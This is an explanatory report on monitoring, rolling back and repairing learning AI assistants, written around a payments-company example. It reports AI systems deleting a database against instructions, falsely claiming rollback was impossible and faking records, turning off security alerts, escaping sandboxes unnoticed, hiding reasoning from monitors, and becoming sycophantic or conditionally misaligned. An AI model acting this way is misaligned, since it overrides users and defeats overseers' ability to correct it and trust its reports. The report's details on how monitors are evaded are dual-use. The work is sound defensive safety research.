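Kaplan used the same code to show both the value and the weakness of internal readings. He took a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and trained it on medical advice. He varied the share of harmful advice and tested whether the model would take more resources or access than it needed. In the table, drift is the percentage-point change in the rate of safe answers compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

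| Harmful share of training data | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At 75%, the model would have passed ordinary probes even though its disposition had changed a lot. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. A company that tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money could therefore release behaviour that never appeared in its tests. It should run its probes both with and without reasoning.

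However, training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful advice later did, and the correct advice did not make the model behave less safely. So an internal reading can show that a model has changed without showing that the change is bad. To find that out, the developer needs to compare the model with a copy trained on harmless material.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness rose most in models trained on false answers. The same traits were already visible when the researchers ran the training data through the original model, so a developer might use persona vectors to screen data as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests measuring a deployed model's distance from its intended character in real time. All these methods need access to the model's internals,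 which customers who rent a model over the internet don't have. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) is designed for these customers and compares prompts with examples that users have written. It reports which example matched, such as a mistake the user had already pointed out.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Reasoning models also produce reasoning text that a monitor can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this text can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. The reasoning can show, for example, that an assistant skipped an approval because it thought nobody would check.

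This evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for AISI, reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing could also plan a fairly complicated action with no trace in its written reasoning.

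Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning on request 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. AISI found that models still struggle to keep something out of their reasoning when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it unprompted.

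Monitoring only a model's actions has limits too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

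Showing a monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked simulated security work by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of cases or explained the result, but plausible justifications may have persuaded the monitor. Models from the same family may also share blind spots.

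AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. This suggests that the payments company should investigate suspicious reasoning but never let innocent reasoning excuse a suspicious action. It could have one monitor check only the actions and another read the reasoning, and investigate if either flags a problem. It should also track how much the assistant writes, since OpenAI found that some agents write much less when they know a monitor is reading.

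### When to raise an alarm

Suppose the company runs 200 independent probes a day and the assistant normally gives a harmful response to 1% of them. It should expect two failures a day. If the rate rises to 3%, it should expect six. When failures are rare and independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures on a day with an expected number *m* is approximately

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!

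If the company raises an alarm at six or more failures, the chance of a false alarm on a given day is the sum of this formula over *k* = 6, 7, 8 and so on, with *m* = 2. The sum is 1.7%, or about one false alarm in 60 days. With *m* = 6, the rule catches the change on about 55% of days.

A lower threshold catches the change sooner but causes more needless restorations if the company restores an earlier snapshot after every alarm. The last column adds the two costs, using the invented figures from the earlier reset calculation. A harmful disposition starts on one day in 1,000 and costs $400,000 a day. Restoring a fully taught assistant loses about $100,000 of learning.

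| Failures that raise an alarm | False alarm once in | Change caught on a given day | Average days to catch it | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 days | 85% | 1.2 | $14,800 |
| 5 | 19 days | 71% | 1.4 | $5,800 |
| 6 | 60 days | 55% | 1.8 | $2,400 |
| 7 | 220 days | 39% | 2.5 | $1,500 |
| 8 | 2.5 years | 26% | 3.9 | $1,700 |

With these figures, the best threshold is seven, even though it misses the change on most days, because waiting an extra day or so does less harm than repeatedly discarding good learning.

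The false-alarm rate depends on whether the probes are independent. Kaplan found that using several wordings of one question could triple the variance of a comparison. If the company drew new questions each day and asked each in six wordings, and this tripled the variance, an alarm set at six failures could go off by chance about every 11 days instead of every 60.

A daily rule also tends to miss small changes. If the failure rate rises only to 1.5%, the expected number of failures is three a day, and an alarm set at six sounds on about 8% of days. The company can add an alarm based on the monthly total, which would be expected to rise from 60 to 90. An alarm set at 80 would catch this change in about 87% of months, and would sound in fewer than 1% of months if the rate had not changed.

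Both rules can miss behaviour that depends on context. Suppose only two of the 200 probes involve large payments, and the assistant has learned to skip approval for all large payments. It fails both probes every day, but the other 198 still produce about two failures, so the total reaches six on only about 14% of days. A separate rule for large payments would flag this at once, because at the normal rate both probes would fail together only about once in 27 years. If the assistant skips approval only on the last day of the quarter, and no probe mentions that day, no threshold will catch it, and the company will have to rely on its records of real payments.

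### Keeping the monitor separate from the learner

Chan warns that a learning system may overfit to repeated tests, especially if the results become part of its feedback. The assistant might save a note that questions in a certain style are tests, or training on its logs might reinforce its answers to the tests. Suppose the assistant has learned in one of these ways to answer half of the 200 probes safely every time. If its failure rate on everything else rises to 3%, the company sees three failures a day instead of six, and the chance of an alarm falls from 55% to 8%.

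The company should therefore run probes on a copy of the assistant that cannot save notes or update its weights, and delete the copy afterwards. It should keep probes and answers out of any logs it uses for training, and replace some of the questions regularly. Adding a few new questions each month and comparing the results with those on the old ones would show whether the assistant does suspiciously well on questions it might have seen.

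The company also needs to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. OpenAI says that, for similar reasons, it avoids putting strong training pressure directly on its models' reasoning. Without the verdicts, the assistant can't learn directly from the failures the monitor finds, but the company can write new examples of the same fault for training and keep the original cases for measurement.

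A monitor that learned from the same experience as the assistant could drift with it. If it read the shared memory store, it might also be persuaded by the note that an engineer prefers to skip approvals. If it learned what is normal from recent behaviour, it would come to accept a gradual decline. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes researchers' concern about a similar process in AI companies, where code written by agents becomes the standard for reviewing new code. Any consistent blind spot can then end up in the tests meant to catch it.

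A monitor that never changes keeps judging a new model by rules written for the old one. The company should update the monitor on a schedule separate from the assistant's learning, and check each new version against cases that people have labelled. A monitor from a different developer would also be less likely to share the assistant's blind spots.

A learning AI should have no control over the alerts used to monitor it. Infobae mentions an agent at OpenAI whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and turned off security alerts. A learning system could save that misunderstanding and keep repeating it.

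### What each alarm should trigger

After most alarms, the company should first run more tests. Suppose it sets its daily threshold at four failures, which gives a false alarm about once a week, and runs 1,000 new probes after every alarm. It should expect ten of these to fail at the normal rate and 30 at a 3% rate. If it withdraws the assistant only when 20 or more fail, it will do so needlessly about once in five and a half years and still catch a rise to 3% on about 83% of days. This is faster and more accurate than setting the daily threshold at seven and restoring a snapshot after every alarm.

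| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Four or more failures in the daily probes, a cluster of complaints, or an unusual internal reading | More tests, including some with reasoning off and some without the memory store |
| 15 to 19 failures among the 1,000 new probes, or a confirmed rise in unwarranted refusals | Pause learning and require approval for risky actions |
| 20 or more failures, or one confirmed serious act, such as an unapproved payment, sabotage or switching off a monitor | Withdraw the assistant |

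During a pause, the assistant keeps working but doesn't save notes or update its weights. This stops the problem from growing and loses only a few days of learning, but any harmful lesson remains, so risky actions need approval. With these thresholds, the company would pause needlessly about once every three months. If the assistant has become too suspicious, a pause is usually enough at first, because engineers can take refused requests to the original version while someone looks for the cause.

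A single serious act, such as an unapproved transfer of $1 million, justifies withdrawing the system without a statistical test, even if the system passes every probe. Before restoring an earlier snapshot, the company should save the current one and its logs, since investigators will need them.

Some harm happens too fast for any of these responses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that reviews arrive about 30 minutes later. That is soon enough to undo most code changes, but a payment may already have gone through, so the payments company needs a check that can block a transfer. It also needs a named person with the authority to withdraw the assistant at any hour. According to the same report, researchers who examined what leading AI companies had published about such roles found a named role that could approve a model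 for temporary use before an audit was complete, but none responsible for withdrawing it.

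## Restoring an earlier snapshot

Suppose the payments company has withdrawn its assistant because it paid a supplier $40,000 without asking anyone. The company has a snapshot from each of the last 30 days, as well as the original version that evaluators tested. To go back safely, it should take these steps:

1. Pause learning, so that the assistant saves no more notes and no training run uses its recent logs.
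2. Save the faulty version, with its memory store and logs, where investigators can study it but engineers can't use it.
3. Find when the change began.
4. Restore a snapshot from before that date.
5. Retest it, including on a copy of the request that led to the unapproved payment.
6. Remove whatever caused the change.
7. Let the assistant learn again, under closer watch than before.

The second step, keeping the faulty version, is easy to skip in a hurry. If the company overwrites that version, it loses the only system that shows the fault and can't later check whether a fix would have worked. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard rollback, which removes a faulty version from use at once, from soft demotion, which also takes it out of use but keeps it available for tests.

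People or a separate program should carry out the restoration, not the faulty assistant. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to touch anything. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. The technology news site The Stack reports that the agent had also generated fake user records to hide the mistake. Vanlightly concludes that the errors that lead an agent to do damage can also ruin its attempts at repair.

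### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one rollback. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model was not learning live, since OpenAI trained the update itself and then released it. But the training drew partly on users' reactions, and a system that learns live from such reactions could develop a similar fault.

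The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

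Tests before release mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Most users therefore had the update for about four days, even though OpenAI had the previous version ready. A company that runs a learning system should prepare a quick temporary measure, such as changing the instructions, because a full restoration may take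 a day.

Restoring the previous version also meant losing the update's improvements, at least for a while, and it did not fix the training process. OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback, add sycophancy tests, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. Without such changes, the next update could have had the same fault.

OpenAI also found that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring an earlier model doesn't change those memories, so a snapshot has to include them too.

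### What a snapshot must contain

Lonkar divides an agent's configuration into six parts, and each of them can carry a fault past a restoration that leaves it out.

| Part | At the payments company | What could happen if the snapshot omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with any add-on weights | Old notes load into a newer model that interprets them differently |
| Instructions | The standing text about approvals | A loosened rule stays in force |
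| Memory store | Notes, summaries and the index used to search them | The bad note loads again the next morning |
| Tools | Saved scripts and connections to other software | An old script still skips a check |
| Coordinating program | The order of steps and how the system combines answers | A step that favours compliant answers remains |
| Permissions and limits | Which accounts the assistant can use | The assistant keeps access that it gained later |

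A company that rents its model should also check how long the vendor will keep the old version available, because a snapshot is incomplete without that version.

Many agent products save much less than this. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines five systems that let an agent return to an earlier point in its work. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's progress through a task but not the files it works on. Hermes and Cline save the project's files. By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 megabytes and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project, so daily checkpoints would not go back a month. E2B saves a whole simulated computer, including its memory and running programs.

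The researchers ran 347 tasks on each system, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches that could affect the result. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, something inside the system that the agent relied on did not return to its earlier state. In about 70% of the runs with Hermes and Cline, the restored parts contradicted one another, which never happened with the other three systems. E2B had neither problem.

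If an operator restores only part of a system, the old and new parts can contradict each other and make the system less safe than either the old version or the new one. For example, an agent might fix a security flaw in a file, test the file and record that it passed. If the operator then restores the file from before the fix but keeps the later record, the agent may release the flawed file as tested.

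These checkpoints recorded unfinished tasks, so the percentages don't measure how often restoration would fail to remove a learned disposition. But the payments company could make the same mistake by restoring last month's weights and keeping this month's notes. It should briefly pause the assistant, save all six parts at the same moment, and practise restoring them before it needs to.

### What restoration cannot undo

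Restoring a snapshot changes the assistant but doesn't undo what it has already done. The supplier still has the $40,000, and if the assistant emailed confidential prices to a customer who has read them, the customer still knows them. The Stack reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage in China. Amazon blamed user error and overly broad permissions. Restoring an earlier version of Kiro would not have ended the outage.

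The company can make some of this damage reversible, but only if it prepares before the assistant causes it. Vanlightly recommends methods that databases already use, such as logging every operation before applying it, keeping old versions of data and making secure, read-only backups.

Restoration can also cause new harm, because the assistant no longer has a record of what it did after the snapshot. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500, crashes, is restored to a point before the transfer, and pays again. Payment services can often recognise a repeated request by its identification number, but the restored agent may generate a new one. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen exactly once.

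Changing whether the agent acts or records the action first doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to resources. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. The payments company therefore needs a permanent list of payments, each with a fixed number, kept outside the snapshot and never rolled back. The restored assistant should check this list before paying anyone.

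An old snapshot can also be out of date. An assistant restored from a 12-day-old snapshot might send documents to an employee who left last week. In 11% of Wu and colleagues' runs, the restored agent depended on something outside it that had since changed. Before the restored assistant starts work, the company should update its lists of staff, suppliers and permissions, and cancel any approvals the assistant has already used.

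Other agents may have copies of what the assistant learned. If the payments assistant wrote a note about skipping approval and the hospital's scheduling agent copied it, restoring the payments assistant leaves the scheduling agent unchanged. Similarly, if two copies of the assistant inside the company share a memory store, restoring one leaves the other unchanged, and the unrestored copy could then pass the note back. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover everything derived from a bad memory, including summaries, add-on weights and merged checkpoints, and that operators should retest the system afterwards. A record of which notes came from which, like the one Ouyang and Hou's system keeps, makes the copies much easier to find.

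### Finding when the change began

The company first needs a test that the current version fails and the original version passes. It can build one from its records of the unapproved payment, using the same request, files and date. The payment software should be simulated so that no money moves. As with the daily probes, the company should run the test on copies of the AI that can't save notes.

If every version after the onset fails the test and every earlier one passes, the company doesn't need to test all 30 snapshots. It can test one near the middle and discard about half the remaining dates each time. Here is the search when the change began on day 19:

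| Snapshot tested | Result | Possible first bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | Passes | 16 to 30 |
| Day 22 | Fails | 16 to 22 |
| Day 19 | Fails | 16 to 19 |
| Day 17 | Passes | 18 or 19 |
| Day 18 | Passes | 19 |

With *n* snapshots, the search takes about log₂ *n* tests, which is five for 30 days and nine for a year. The company can then restore day 18 and read the notes and logs from just before day 19 to find the cause.

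This works badly when the fault is intermittent. Suppose the bad versions skip approval for only 2% of large payments. A test with 20 payments then catches a bad version with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The search above needed the versions from days 22 and 19 to both fail their tests, which would now happen only about 11% of the time. A missed fault always sends the search towards later dates, so the company would end up restoring a version that already has the fault. Each test would need about 228 payments to catch a bad version 99% of the time.

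If good versions also fail occasionally, the company has to compare failure rates. If good versions fail 1% of probes and a bad version fails 3%, a test with 1,000 probes and a limit of 20 failures misses the bad version about 2% of the time. A search with five such tests would go wrong at most about one time in ten.

A fault can also disappear and come back. For instance, the assistant might save a harmful note on day 8. By day 13, newer notes have pushed it past line 200 of the index, so it no longer loads automatically. On day 24 an engineer tidies the file, and the note loads again. The search would find that days 15 and 22 pass, days 26 and 24 fail, and day 23 passes. The company would restore day 23 with the harmful note still in the file, and the note could load again the next time someone tidies it. Testing all 30 snapshots would reveal the failures from day 8 to day 12, but it would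 take six times as many tests.

When an AI drifts gradually, the day the problem appears to start depends on the failure rate the company sets as its limit. If the rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the month, a limit of 2% puts the start at about day 15, when half of the change has already happened. Instead of looking for a start date, the company should compare each snapshot with the original version and decide how much difference it can accept.

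The search is useless if the fault never appears in the test. An assistant that skips approval only on the last day of a quarter, or only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, would pass on all 30 days. If the company can't reproduce the unapproved payment, it can look for the cause in the notes, but it should use the original version until it finds the cause.

Even when the search succeeds, it may be worth restoring a snapshot from a few days earlier. With the invented figures from the reset calculation, restoring day 15 instead of day 18 loses about $5,800 of learning, while a harmful disposition costs $400,000 a day. Even if the company would notice the fault within a day, day 15 is the better choice if there is more than about a 1.5% chance that day 18 has the fault and day 15 doesn't.

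### How much to restore

Restoring the whole snapshot is the safest choice when the company doesn't know where the fault is, but it discards everything the assistant has learned since. If the company uses the tests described earlier to trace the fault to the memory store, it may be able to restore only the memory and keep the newer weights. If it traces the fault to the weights, it can restore those and keep the memory, but it should check the notes stored there because the faulty model may have written some of them.

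The fault can also depend on both. The company can find out by testing the four combinations of old and current weights with old and current memory. Suppose the rates of unapproved payments are:

| | Old memory | Current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1% | 1% |
| Current weights | 1% | 12% |

Here the old model treats a new note as a mild preference, while the retrained model treats it as a rule. Restoring either the weights or the notes would bring the rate back to 1%. But if the company restored only the weights, the note would still be there the next time training made the model follow notes more strictly. The company should restore both, or restore one and find the cause in the other.

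A third choice is to restore everything and then put back the useful lessons after screening them. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested something similar within single tasks. When an agent got stuck, their system returned it and its surroundings to an earlier point but kept a summary of what it had learned from the failed attempt. On simulated science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, the success rates were:

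| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with no recovery method | 67.9% |
| Restore, without keeping lessons | 69.4% |
| Keep lessons, without restoring | 70.5% |
| Restore and keep lessons | 76.8% |

*AgentRewind* (2026) takes a similar approach, restoring an agent and its environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts.

Yu and colleagues' summary keeps general facts about the environment, a history of what the agent tried, and the reasons for the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the agent's current situation, because restoring the snapshot may have made them false. Similarly, the payments company could keep a note that a supplier has changed its invoice format. It should drop a note that this month's invoices are already paid, and rely on the permanent payment list instead.

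These experiments measured task success, and the agents had made mistakes rather than acquired harmful dispositions. When the fault is a disposition, one of the kept lessons may have caused it, so the screening has to be stricter. Facts about suppliers and software are safer to restore than lessons about when to ask permission, though even harmless-looking lessons have made agents less safe. If the company has 60 notes from the lost days, it could add ten at a time and run the probes after each batch. If a batch fails, the company can remove it and test smaller parts of it. The final test should include all the restored notes, in case they are harmful only in combination.

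Putting lessons back into weights is harder. The developer has to retrain the restored model on screened examples, which takes computing time and may not reproduce the same skills. Logs from the discarded version are less useful for a model like Cursor's Composer, which trains best on the current version's own actions. It may be more efficient to let the restored model relearn those lessons from new work.

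### Testing the restored version against current conditions

A snapshot that was safe last month may not be safe now. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that decide whether an agent may take a protected action. The aim was usually to make the programs more efficient without making them less safe. One shortcut was to check a permission once and reuse the answer until the permission's version number changed. Programs with this shortcut passed every test.

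The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a permission without changing that number. After this change, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took actions without permission. The original programs, which checked every time, still worked correctly.

In a second experiment, the system kept an archive of old programs and chose among them by their old test scores. It continued to run unsafe programs in 22 of 48 cases, although the archive always contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores with the new tests and let the system continue, all 48 cases ended with correct programs. Three of those programs still acted without permission in separate tests with new combinations of events, so even up-to-date tests can miss a fault.

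Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend validated rollback, which restores an old version only if it passes the current tests and otherwise pauses the system. In a comparison over 12 rounds of rewriting, this method ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting testing. Always returning to the original would have been safe in these tasks but would have lost every improvement. After a different rule change, no old program was valid, so the system had to pause until a model wrote a new one.

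A company can also detect a fault, reject every proposed fix and leave the faulty version running because nothing better is available. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program was unsafe and returning to the original was safe.

The version from which learning resumes also matters. In one experiment, language models had six rounds to revise each of 42 programs that had become unsafe. At the end, 14 cases were still unsafe when the models started from the faulty version, compared with one when they started from the original. The advantage of the original varied a lot between models and came mostly from the weakest model, so a stronger one may repair a faulty version about as well as it improves a clean one.

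These programs followed explicit rules about permission, and it is much easier to test for such rules than to test whether an assistant distrusts its users. The experiments still support retesting an old snapshot before relying on it.

Qin and colleagues measured how often a rollback succeeds, using a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. After installing an upgraded skill, they disturbed the robot with sensor noise, delayed movements, shifted objects or all three at once. The system was supposed to detect the problem and return to the previous version of the skill. It restored a safe, working state in 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%), which were split evenly across five random seeds (repeated runs with different random conditions). The rate was between 78% and 82% for every kind of disturbance.

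This experiment was about robot upgrades and performance, so it doesn't estimate how often a rollback would remove hostility or suspicion. It does show that having an old version doesn't guarantee recovery. One likely reason for the failures is that the old skill had to work with the same noisy sensors and slow joints as the new one. Qin and colleagues also estimated that the success rate would fall to 58.3% if they stopped checking before each upgrade that the system could recover from it. They calculated that figure mostly from the existing runs instead of repeating the experiment.

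### Relapse

The restored assistant goes back to the same engineers, files and rewards that changed it the first time. It may relapse because the engineers still dislike confirmations, or because of a planted instruction in a file, a note in another agent's memory or a reward that favours speed over care. The over-defensive agent described earlier might relapse simply if its context window were restored with old attack messages still in it.

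In the household experiments of Zhao and colleagues, most of the loss of safety came early, and no model later returned to its initial level. An assistant restored to an early snapshot may therefore relapse quickly, and waiting for it to recover on its own is unlikely to help.

Removing most of the cause may not prevent a relapse. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance each day of learning to skip approvals. Over 30 days, its chance of relapsing is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the company screens out half of the harmful lessons, the daily chance falls to 2.5%, but the 30-day chance is still about 53%. To bring the 30-day chance below 6%, the company has to cut the daily chance to about 0.2%.

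The company can use the saved logs to test its fix before the assistant returns to work. It can take two copies of the restored version, apply the fix to one, and let both learn from the recorded requests of days 19 to 30 in a simulated environment. If only the copy without the fix starts skipping approvals, the fix probably works. If neither copy does, the test hasn't reproduced the cause. The simulation won't exactly match the original period, because the engineers' later requests depended on what the original assistant did, and a restored copy may act differently.

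When learning resumes, the company should run more probes than usual, have a person read every new note about approvals or trust, and keep requiring a second person to approve every payment. These measures should last longer than the 19 days the fault took to appear the first time. If the fault returns anyway, the company should stop the assistant from learning about approvals, or from learning at all, until someone has found the cause.

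## Repairing a system without restoring it

The payments company may have no earlier snapshot that passes its current tests, or going back may erase a year of useful learning. In either case, it could try to repair the assistant it has. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) made an early case for this in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, arguing that resetting a misbehaving agent is not always feasible and that it is often better to correct the behaviour while keeping the useful traits the agent has learned.

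They proposed two treatments borrowed from psychiatry. Correctional training, modelled on behavioural therapy, retrains the agent in controlled situations so that new experiences counteract the harmful ones. The other treatment, which they compared to medication, alters the agent's rewards from outside so that it learns to act differently. They warned that deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory could make its behaviour worse, because a small change to a complex system can have large effects elsewhere.

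The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Researchers have since tested versions of all three ideas on language models, but mostly to restore lost refusals or reverse emergent misalignment. None of the studies below tried to repair an assistant that had learned to distrust or resist its users.

### Corrective retraining

The early results differ widely. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models a short round of safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

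Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained two small models to refuse every harmful request in a test, then trained them on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. The models then answered between 60% and 86% of the harmful requests. Training on ten safety examples brought the figure back to zero. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

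Guo and colleagues think ordinary training left the models able to recognise harmful requests but broke the link between recognising and refusing. They tested this on one model by copying last-layer activations from the undamaged version into the damaged one at the point where it begins its answer. This restored 97% of the model's original preference for refusing over complying. The broken link may also explain the poor result of Shao and colleagues, whose model had never been trained to refuse and so had little to reconnect. But the two studies used different models and methods, so this is only a guess.

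A repair can bring back a model's refusals without bringing back its other abilities. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, training on the 5,000 ordinary examples had cut the score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge from 63% to 28%, where guessing would give 25%. The repair raised it by about half a point. The ability tests were all multiple-choice, so they could not show whether the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless requests. A low rate of harmful answers doesn't rule this out. Just forcing a damaged model to begin each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 60% to 2%, but an assistant repaired that way would be useless to the engineers.

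Brief retraining can also reverse emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow bad task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) retrained a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although it was unrelated to code.

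The subject of the retraining data still mattered. After the full retraining, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject had suppressed the wider misbehaviour but left more of the original habit. So if the payments company's assistant has stopped asking for approval, its retraining should include many examples about approval as well as examples of general good conduct. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had also not returned to their original levels by the end of retraining, and Wang and colleagues say their result does not show that light retraining can fix every kind of misalignment.

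### Whether the reversal lasts

A repaired assistant goes back to the same engineers, so the company needs to know whether the same kind of experience can spoil it again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further bad advice did not seem to bring it back.

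Then the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a repaired model could become misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment and its reversal are both less robust than earlier work suggested, but they don't claim the effect is absent. Their evidence comes from one model and eight test questions. It is enough to show that a repair may succeed for a superficial reason, and that an operator shouldn't rely on it to protect the model from later harmful training.

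### Conditional misalignment

More worryingly, the repaired model may still have the fault but show it only in certain settings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues investigated this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then retrained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The retrained model passed the standard tests, giving almost no misaligned answers and doing about as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness.

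The researchers then asked the same questions but added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the original training. The model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. The original GPT-4o never did. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is only about ten answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, they also found the pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

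The effect was much larger when the training data mixed good and bad examples from the start, as happens when a system learns from ordinary work. A copy of GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test. With the coding instruction, that rose to 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave good advice to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

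Evans warned in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that such repairs may hide misalignment instead of removing it, because evaluators don't know which triggers to test. Dubiński and colleagues still think the repairs can be worth making, since they often remove the misbehaviour in ordinary settings and make it rarer in other settings.

A coding assistant would constantly encounter a trigger that looks like code. The company should therefore test a repaired assistant with prompts that resemble the experience that caused the fault, including the same engineers' phrasing, file formats and tools. It also needs many such prompts. If a fault appears in 0.41% of answers, the company needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

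Two easier checks are unreliable. One is the score that the retraining itself produces. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests by using DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. In one attempt, the model learned to tell the better answers from the worse ones almost perfectly, but its own answers did not change.

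The other is to ask the model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by first training a model on documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good values. After the model had learned to cheat, it endorsed this view when asked, but it was still broadly misaligned.

### Changing the rewards

Changing a system's rewards, which Behzadan and colleagues compared to medication, has some support from practice. Cursor stopped its Composer model from issuing broken commands by counting them as failures. Rewards can also affect behavior outside the task being rewarded. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one subject, it often became misaligned in others. The effects of better rewards might spread in the same way, but that experiment measured only the damage from bad ones.

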